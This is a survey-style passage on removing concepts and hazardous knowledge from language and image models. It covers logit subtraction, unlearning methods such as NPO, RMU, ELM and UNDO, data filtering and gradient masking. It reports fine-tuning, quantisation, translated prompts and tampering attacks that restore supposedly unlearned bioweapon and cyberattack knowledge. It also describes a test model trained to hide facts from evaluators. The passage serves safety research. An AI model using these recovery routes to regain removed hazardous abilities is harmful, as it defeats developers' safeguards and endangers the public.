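Like the autoregressive image models described earlier, a language model generates one token at a time by turning logits into probabilities. Subtracting logits divides probabilities, so both ways of avoiding a concept also work for text. Engineers can subtract the logits of unwanted text during generation, or train the model to produce the result of the subtraction directly. Researchers usually call the second approach unlearning.

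### Subtracting logits while the model writes

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered the language model GPT-2 away from toxic text such as insults and threats. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on harmless online comments (the expert) and another on toxic ones (the anti-expert). If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the original model, the expert and the anti-expert, the next token comes from

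steered logits = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

In terms of probabilities, this is P · (P⁺/P⁻)^α, rescaled to sum to one. If there is no expert, the original model takes its place and the formula becomes z − α(z⁻ − z), which is ratio negation applied to each token.

DExperts first discards all but the original model's most probable tokens, which together hold 90% of the probability, so that the ratio doesn't favour absurd ones.

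The researchers generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Plain GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of the prompts, compared with 12.8% for DExperts at α = 2. With the anti-expert alone, the figure was 19.1%, but the text was less fluent. Small experts could steer larger models, and the method also worked on a version of GPT-3 when only its output probabilities were available.

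The original model's weights stay the same, and changing the sign of α reverses the effect. When the experts were trained on positive and negative film reviews, 94.5% of the continuations of neutral prompts were positive at α = 3.2 and 3.8% were positive at α = −3.2.

### Training on the subtracted logits

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, wanted Llama 2, a model from Meta with 7 billion weights, to write as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books. They began by training a copy further on the books, until even a neutral phrase like "His best friends were" led to Ron and Hermione. With v for the original model's logits and v′ for the copy's, they computed

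generic logits = v − α · max(0, v′ − v)

The maximum clips the subtraction, so the formula lowers the scores of only the tokens that the extra training raised. Without the clipping, it would be the DExperts formula with only an anti-expert.

Suppose that only three words can follow "Harry Potter studies", and that the logits are the logarithms of these made-up probabilities:

| | magic | law | abroad |
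|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Copy trained on the books | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Plain subtraction, α = 1 | 16.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Clipped subtraction, α = 1 | 50.0% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Plain subtraction, α = 5 | under 0.001% | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| Clipped subtraction, α = 5 | 16.5% | 62.6% | 20.9% |

At α = 5, the value Eldan and Russinovich used, plain subtraction makes "abroad" almost certain because the books make it the least likely word. Ratio negation favoured landscapes over cats for the same reason. Clipping keeps "law" three times as likely as "abroad", as in the original model. Eldan and Russinovich then took the most probable word, here "law", as the label and fine-tuned the original model to predict such labels when given the text of the books.

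The subtraction fails when the original model is nearly certain. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", Llama 2 gives almost all the probability to Ron or Hermione. Further training may raise the probability of one name and lower that of the other, and subtracting this change only does the reverse. Eldan and Russinovich therefore also replaced about 1,500 names and expressions with generic ones, such as "Jon" for "Harry" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They used the original model's predictions for this altered text as v. The model learned to continue a story about Harry as it would continue one about Jon, much as an image model can learn to treat "Grumpy Cat" as "cat".

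Most of the drop in the model's familiarity with the books seems to have come from the replacement. Subtraction alone barely reduced that familiarity and failed completely on some basic prompts. Replacement alone could match the full method's familiarity score, but it did more damage to the model's general abilities.

The full method lowered the familiarity score from 0.290 to 0.007 in about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning. Eldan and Russinovich published the model and invited others to look for remnants. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model still described Harry Potter and Dumbledore correctly when asked in Russian. On four-option multiple-choice questions, it scored 58.6%, compared with 66.4% for the original, keeping about four fifths of the original's lead over guessing. Some of that lead may come from ruling out implausible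 answers, which a model that had never seen the books could also do.

### Experts and novices

The multiple-choice scores come from Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*. Their own method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), adapts the idea behind ESD to text. It doesn't need a second model, because the original model can imitate different kinds of writers. One prompt introduces a text as the work of an expert in, say, bioweapons, and another as the work of a novice. The target for each next token is proportional to

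P(token) · [P(token | novice) / P(token | expert)]^η

By Bayes' rule, the bracket is proportional to how much more likely the text is to come from a novice than from an expert. The model therefore acts as its own classifier, as in classifier-free guidance, and "novice" is the second concept to keep.

ELM trains a small set of added weights to match this target on passages about the concept, while a second loss preserves the model's predictions on other texts. ESD trains only on a concept's name, but ELM used 5,000 passages for biology, so ELM's training covers many more of the contexts where the knowledge appears.

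The main test was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. ELM lowered the biology score of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, from 64.4% to 29.7%, while the model's general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 56.6%. On Harry Potter, ELM reached 38.3%. An automated search also failed to find a hostile prompt that would get an answer about making influenza more virulent. However, these results only concern what the model writes in response to prompts.

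### Lowering the probability of a text

Gradient ascent uses no steered target. On text, it minimises log P(text) for the unwanted passages.

As with pictures, this loss has no lower limit. Reducing a probability from 100% to 1% lowers its logarithm by 4.6, and so does reducing it from 1% to 0.01%, although the second change makes almost no difference to what the model writes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show in a simple classifier that the gradient stays about the same size even after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer, so the weights keep changing at about the same rate. Other texts depend on the same weights, so the model eventually writes gibberish. Eldan and Russinovich point out that penalising "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" mostly damages what the model has learned about how people introduce themselves.

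Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows this down. Let r be the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is the average of

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

which can't fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, and with β = 1 it is about 0.02 once the text has become a hundred times less likely. In the simple classifier, the distance the weights move grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

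Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then make it forget some of them. For comparison, they can fine-tune a fresh copy on only the remaining authors, which takes little compute. When asked to forget 10% of the authors, only models trained with NPO plus ordinary training on the other authors gave answers that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from the reference model's. Models trained with gradient ascent never met that standard and soon became far less similar to the reference.

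Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one, and the test looked only at answers. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also compares relearning by fine-tuning the models on the forgotten authors again. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO regained the knowledge quickly. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as the reference, so by this standard none of the methods had removed the knowledge.

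### Retraining on some facts and testing others

For facts learned in a model's main training, a never-trained reference is very expensive to build. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way around this. They divide the facts into two groups, T and V:

1. An unlearning method tries to remove both groups from the model.
2. An attacker fine-tunes the model on T.
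3. The researchers test the model on V.

The facts in V have to be independent of those in T, so that nobody could work them out from T. For example, the date of a treaty in T doesn't help to date an unrelated earthquake in V. Fine-tuning on T can undo a general tendency to withhold or garble answers, but it can't teach the facts in V. If the model gets those right again, the information must already have been in its weights. The experiment that trained an image model on naked men and then asked it for women used similar reasoning, but facts are easier to keep independent than images of men's and women's bodies.

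Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The first combined gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on other text. The second trained the model on wrong answers. The third, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activations on unwanted text towards a random vector. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The attacker had 628 facts, and the test used 157 others.

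After the attack, every method's accuracy on V was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. This ratio somewhat overstates recovery, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, guessing alone would give a ratio of 42%. A ratio of 88% would then mean that about 79% of the original model's advantage over guessing had returned, which would still be most of the knowledge.

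Making the unlearning stronger didn't help much. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on knowledge the model was supposed to keep had fallen to 25%, and retraining on T still brought back most of the forgotten dates. Severe damage to the model had not removed the knowledge, as was also the case with the most damaged nudity-erased image models.

They also invented people with random birth years and fine-tuned the model on them before unlearning. The ratio stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after fine-tuning on T. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, models unlearned with those two methods came close to that accuracy, so the methods may have removed most of the information. Facts from a short fine-tuning run therefore seem easier to remove than facts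 from the main training. TOFU also uses freshly taught facts, so good results on it may not carry over to facts from the main training.

But a low score on V doesn't prove removal. If a model hid each fact in a different way, fine-tuning on T wouldn't recover the facts in V. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by teaching birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then training only the second half to hide some of them. Fine-tuning on T raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. The test worked even though the model hid only some people's birthdays, but more thorough hiding might defeat it.

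### Do newer methods do better?

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, using five attacks through prompts and six that changed the model's weights or activations. The table shows the original model and four of the methods. Representation rerouting redirects the activations for unwanted text, and Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates attacks on the weights during training. The last column is a score out of 10 for the quality of longer answers.

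| Method | Plain questions | Best prompt attack | Best change to weights or activations | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

ELM had lowered the score to chance, but the strongest attack restored it completely. Only TAR withstood the attacks, and its model could barely write. The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The training texts were biology papers, which may have taught the models something, but one step could hardly have taught them that much.

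Two methods from 2025 and 2026 do much better on Deeb and Roger's test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, first looked at why earlier unlearning comes undone so easily. A model's activations vary mostly along a few dominant directions that many texts share, and unlearning mainly changes the activations along those directions. In their simplified analysis, the share of a change that T steps of retraining reverse is about

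1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction and c is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 99% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 4.5% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Training on unrelated pictures may undo the erasure of an image concept in a similar way.

One remedy is to leave the dominant directions out when updating the weights. CIR, from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), removes them from the gradient. Xiao and colleagues' Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes them from the activations before computing the loss. The table shows accuracy on V before and after retraining on T. In the last two rows, the loss makes some layers' outputs as different as possible from the originals.

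| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The best combination ended only slightly above guessing, and it lowered general-knowledge scores by at most 1.3 points, compared with 8 to 20 for RMU. Resistance to retraining therefore doesn't require damaging the whole model.

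It is harder to say whether the facts are gone. Xiao and colleagues describe the minor directions as storing information specific to individual texts, so their method may change how the model handles each fact separately. Deeb and Roger's test is weakest in this case, because retraining on T can't reveal V if each fact is hidden in its own way. The low scores are the best sign so far that language models can lose knowledge, but very thorough hiding would also produce them. Xiao and colleagues leave hostile prompts and compression of the weights to later work.

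Compressing a model after unlearning is a useful test of whether the knowledge was removed, because compression can't teach the model anything. To save memory, engineers often round a model's weights to a few possible values, which is called quantisation. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.51 to 0.53 and the available values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, both round to 0.5 and the edit disappears. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which rounding brought unlearned knowledge back, so the edited weights must have kept it. The survey adds that most unlearning experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion weights, far smaller than many models in use.

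Other recent results are mixed. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) presents an extra training stage that reduces how much forgotten knowledge an attacker can recover after unlearning with gradient ascent, RMU or NPO, but the attacker still recovers more by using more of the forgotten data. A model unlearned with the method in *BLADE* (2026) reveals almost nothing when asked directly about TOFU's fictitious authors, but it reveals more after someone retrains it on them. Part of that increase could come from the retraining teaching the model those facts again.

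### Facts that follow from other facts

Suppose a model forgets that Ruth is Ben's grandmother but retains the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ruth is Anna's mother, so it can still deduce the forgotten fact. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this superficial unlearning. In deep unlearning, the target must no longer follow from the remaining facts under a given set of rules, and as few other facts as possible should be lost. Here, the model would also have to forget one of the two facts about mothers, but the target fact doesn't determine which. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) presents a method that searches for the supporting facts and selects which ones to remove.

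Deep unlearning requires more than removal. A reference model trained on everything except the statement about Ben's grandmother would still have learned about both mothers, so it could also work out the answer. An edited model that did no better than this reference would have lost the statement itself but could still tell a user who Ben's grandmother is. Image models have a milder version of this problem. For example, a generator trained without Disney's drawings learned Mickey Mouse from people's photographs. The problem is milder because there is no rule for deriving a picture of a church from pictures of walls and towers, as there is for deriving many facts from others.

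Knowledge can also come from the prompt. An optimised input might covertly supply it to an image model, but a language model's user can paste in a page from a textbook. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a model which has truly lost some knowledge may use it again when a prompt supplies it. They conclude that even perfect unlearning can't keep a capable model from helping with a forbidden task, and that developers will still need to filter inputs and outputs.

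## Does building a new model without the concept remove it?

A model trained from scratch on data that lacks a concept meets the standard for removal by definition, because removal is judged against a model that was never trained on the concept. In practice, nobody can inspect every picture or page in a large training set, and retraining is expensive. We therefore need to know whether retraining from scratch helps when the data is uncleaned, and how close a model trained on imperfectly cleaned data comes to that reference model.

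### The same outputs in old weights and in new ones

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether training new weights removes unwanted abilities from small language models. One task was to remove Korean while keeping English, and the other was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. For each task, they trained one model on everything and a reference model without the unwanted material. In the language task, the full model had 100 million weights and was trained on a billion tokens of each language, while its reference was trained only on the English.

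Lee and colleagues then copied the reference's behaviour into two other networks by distillation, which trains a "student" network to match a "teacher" network's next-token probabilities. One student started as the full model and the other with random weights. Both learned to give nearly the same outputs as the reference, including on the unwanted material. They then fine-tuned all three models on the unwanted material for 500 steps, at several learning rates, and compared each model's fastest relearning. The student that started with random weights relearned about as slowly as the reference, while the one that started as the full model relearned much faster.

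That student's outputs already matched those of a model that had never seen Korean, so no erasure target could have improved them. But its weights still held something that made Korean easy to relearn. Replacing ESD's ratio with a perfect complement would therefore not guarantee removal if training starts from the old weights.

Developers who want to erase something rarely have a reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues also made teacher models with three existing suppression methods: RMU, gradient difference and MaxEnt. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the unwanted text with ordinary training on the rest. MaxEnt trains the model to give every token equal probability when the input is unwanted text.

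They distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialised network of the same design, using unlabelled text from the original training data. For both tasks and all three methods, the student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes almost as slowly as the reference. RMU gave the weakest result on arithmetic, probably because its teacher was poor. That teacher solved 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and still solved 6.8% of the others, while MaxEnt's teacher solved 80% and 1.3%.

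This is probably because a student learns only from its teacher's outputs. A perfect MaxEnt teacher gives the same flat prediction after every piece of Korean text, so the student can't learn from it which Korean word follows which. The teacher's weights may still contain Korean, but the student doesn't receive those weights.

If so, distillation should fail when the teacher's outputs do reveal the concept. A model that fits ESD's target perfectly still outputs the concept direction with its sign reversed, so a student that copied its response to "church" would learn about churches even if it started from random weights. Leaving the prompt "church" out of the distillation would avoid this, but the teacher might still generate churches when prompted with "cathedral". Lee and colleagues tested only language models, so this remains a prediction.

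### A cheaper rebuild

Training a student from random weights takes far more computation than fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues' cheaper variant, UNDO, damages the suppressed model's weights instead of discarding them. If θ stands for those weights and N for a set of random ones, the student starts from

(1 − α)θ + αβN

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch. Distillation then trains the student until it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the material it is meant to keep.

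Damaging the model more (a higher α) slowed relearning but made the repair take longer. On the language task, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with computation, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. The arithmetic task needed α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The amount of noise, β, mattered much less than α.

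*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that how far a model's weights have moved does not, by itself, reliably predict how well the model resists relearning. A random change can move the weights a long way and wreck the model without removing anything in particular. UNDO also damages the whole network, but the teacher's outputs then determine which abilities return.

The results were less impressive on a model that people might use in practice. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2, with 2 billion weights, to remove the hazardous knowledge that the WMDP questions test. The model relearned the knowledge more slowly, but its general knowledge score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. Their explanation is plausible, but the benefit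 for large models remains uncertain.

### What happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0

The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered explicit images out of the data before training. Gandikota and colleagues ran the model on the same prompts they had used to test ESD. A detector found exposed body parts in 417 images, compared with 796 for version 1.4 and 134 for the version edited with ESD. A short edit therefore suppressed nudity more than complete retraining did, although this count doesn't show which model would relearn it faster.

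An imperfect filter can explain many of the 417 images. If 1% of five billion pictures are explicit and a filter catches 99% of those, half a million remain, which is plenty for a model to learn from. The detector may also count images that the filter wasn't meant to remove, since paintings and beach photographs can show bare skin without being pornographic. The detector also makes mistakes, and Gandikota and colleagues note that it reports male genitalia too often.

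Another problem with the comparison is that the two versions used different text encoders. Version 1.4 used OpenAI's CLIP, and version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which turns the same prompt into different vectors. Some prompts may have stopped producing nudity because of this change, even if the image-generating network had learned just as much about naked bodies. The new encoder could also have made other prompts more likely to produce nudity.

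So we can't credit the filter with the whole drop from 796 to 417, or treat the remaining 417 as proof that filtering fails. A fair test would train two models with the same encoder and settings, one with the explicit images and one without. Few people can afford to train even one such model. Stable Diffusion 2.0 can't serve as the model trained without nudity, because its training data contained less nudity but still some.

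### Filtering text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made this controlled comparison with language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier for a second check. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computation, and they saw no loss of unrelated knowledge.

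They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as existing safeguards added after training did. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't raise their scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text.

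But the unfiltered model didn't know much either. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it scored 50% on the WMDP biology questions, four points more than a model would get by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore relied on subsets of the questions that are harder to guess. On one subset, where the model has to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

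O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This worked less well than filtering the subject out, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares two ways of filtering medicine out of the training data for models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Document filtering deletes whole documents, while token filtering hides only the medical words and phrases inside them. The largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation after document filtering, and one seven-thousandth after token filtering.

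Short passages in otherwise unrelated documents probably explain much of this difference. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which picked up basic French from occasional French phrases on English pages.

A model trained from scratch without a concept can be nearly as easy to retrain on it as one in which the concept was suppressed. Rathi and Radford measured how many medical tokens each of their largest models needed to catch up with the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many as the model suppressed with RMU, while the model trained with individual tokens hidden needed 13 times as many.

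The filtered models' activations still distinguished medical words from other words almost as well as the unfiltered model's did, but the filtered models were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. They had apparently learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar text without learning much medicine. If an image model has had churches erased but its activations still distinguish them from other buildings, that alone is not good evidence that it can draw a church.

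### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters miss things, so some researchers let the model learn the unwanted material but control where the learning happens. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of each layer for the material they wanted to remove. Their method, selective gradient masking, works as follows:

1. On text labelled as unwanted, only the reserved weights change.
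2. On text labelled as wanted, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
3. On unlabelled text, every weight can change.
4. After training, the developers delete the reserved weights.

Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They then retrained it on a mixture of biology and other articles, and counted the training steps it needed to match an ordinary model on biology.

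| Model | Retraining steps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model suppressed with RMU | 50 |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking, reserved weights deleted | 350 |

By this measure, deleting the reserved weights removed biology as well as strict filtering did. But part of the masked model's resistance to retraining may come from its slightly worse general performance. Its advantage over filtered models with equally weak general performance disappeared later in retraining.

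The main benefit is that mislabelled text does less harm. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the remaining weights had learned only as much Spanish as ordinary training would teach from 965,000 tokens. The unlabelled Spanish text had mostly changed the reserved weights, because those weights already handled Spanish. A filter using the same labels would have let all 144 million tokens into ordinary training.

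In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on models with up to 5 billion weights. They added a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. At every size they tested, switching off a module left a model close to one trained on filtered data. One training run produced every version they wanted, while filtering would have needed five.

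When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, models trained on the filtered data did as well on the subjects that filtering was meant to remove as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. The modules lowered this to 60%, which still left considerable ability in those subjects.

These methods need a new training run. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead tried to move knowledge within models that had already learned it. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Their method, REX, copies the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. It trains the copies on hazardous text and the original experts on general text, then removes the copies and uses RMU to clean up what remains.

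On Qwen3.5, removing the copies lowered the WMDP biology score by 48.4 percentage points and changed the general knowledge score by less than 3 points. After further training on 250 million tokens, the REX model's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the best competing method's rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. The original model scored 83.2%.

But this comparison favours REX. Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back before the further training, so those experts could absorb hazardous knowledge, and then removed them again for the test. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't get those experts. The result shows that a developer can keep training a model without bringing much of the knowledge back into the public version. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a user retrains that version directly.

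### When the parts are enough

Even if a concept is perfectly filtered out of the training data, a model may still be able to produce something close to it. Suppose a data set has no zebras but plenty of horses and striped cloth. A model trained on it might draw something very like a zebra when asked for a horse with black and white stripes. If an erased model does the same, that is no evidence against removal, since the reference model, which never saw a zebra, can do it too.

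If the word "zebra" still worked on its own, that would be evidence against removal. It would also be evidence against removal if the erased model got details missing from the description, such as the short upright mane, right more often than the reference did. A learned input is harder to judge because it might only encode "striped horse", so we would need to compare success rates for that test too.

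If no input may ever produce a zebra, the model must lose horses, stripes or the ability to combine them. No generally useful image generator could meet that requirement. Roland and colleagues likewise warn that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate unwanted abilities from wanted ones when they overlap heavily.

A model trained without examples of a concept can still learn much about it from related material. In one experiment with children's stories, a model trained without any stories in the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model does after 65% of its training, presumably because they share most of their language with other stories. The remaining 35% is a better measure of what a model learns from the category itself than its total score on those stories.

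Hacking may be a similar case. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The released model still exploited software flaws in 81% of the company's test tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. General programming skill could account for much of the 81%. But Moonshot built the model by training Kimi K3 further, and K3 could already solve 33.3% of the tasks, so some of the ability may have come from hacking material in K3's own training. Finding out would require training a model from scratch without that material.

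Artistic styles overlap, so a new model trained without Van Gogh's paintings but with Munch's may imitate Munch less well, though it should still be able to. Erasing Van Gogh's style from an existing model does unnecessary damage to Munch's only if the erased model imitates Munch worse than the new model does. A picture in Munch's style that resembles a Van Gogh doesn't show that Van Gogh's style survived.

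The user study by Gandikota and colleagues shows how blurred these boundaries are. On average, participants rated the artist's real works only 3.85 out of 5 for authenticity. They rated real works by a similar artist 3.16, almost the same as the original model's imitations at 3.21. A model that had never seen the artist might therefore score above 3 just by imitating the similar one. To bring the rating down to 1, the developers would have to remove the similar artist too, and perhaps the artists who resemble that one.

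However, if the filter missed posters and mugs with Van Gogh's paintings on them, the new model was still trained on his style. It therefore can't serve as an example of a model that never saw that style, just as CommonCanvas couldn't serve as one for Mickey Mouse.

Users can also supply the concept themselves. Given a photograph of a zebra and a request to put the animal on a beach, a model never trained on zebras could copy the stripes from the photograph. O'Brien and colleagues tested the equivalent for text with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract, although fine-tuning undid this protection. So suppression, while it lasts, can stop a model from using information a user supplies, which removal can't do.

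Giving a model a picture can still reveal what it has kept, if it has to produce something the picture doesn't show. For example, a researcher could give the erased model a photograph of a celebrity from behind and ask it to show the person's face. If it produced the right face more often than a reference model never trained on that celebrity, the photograph couldn't explain the difference.
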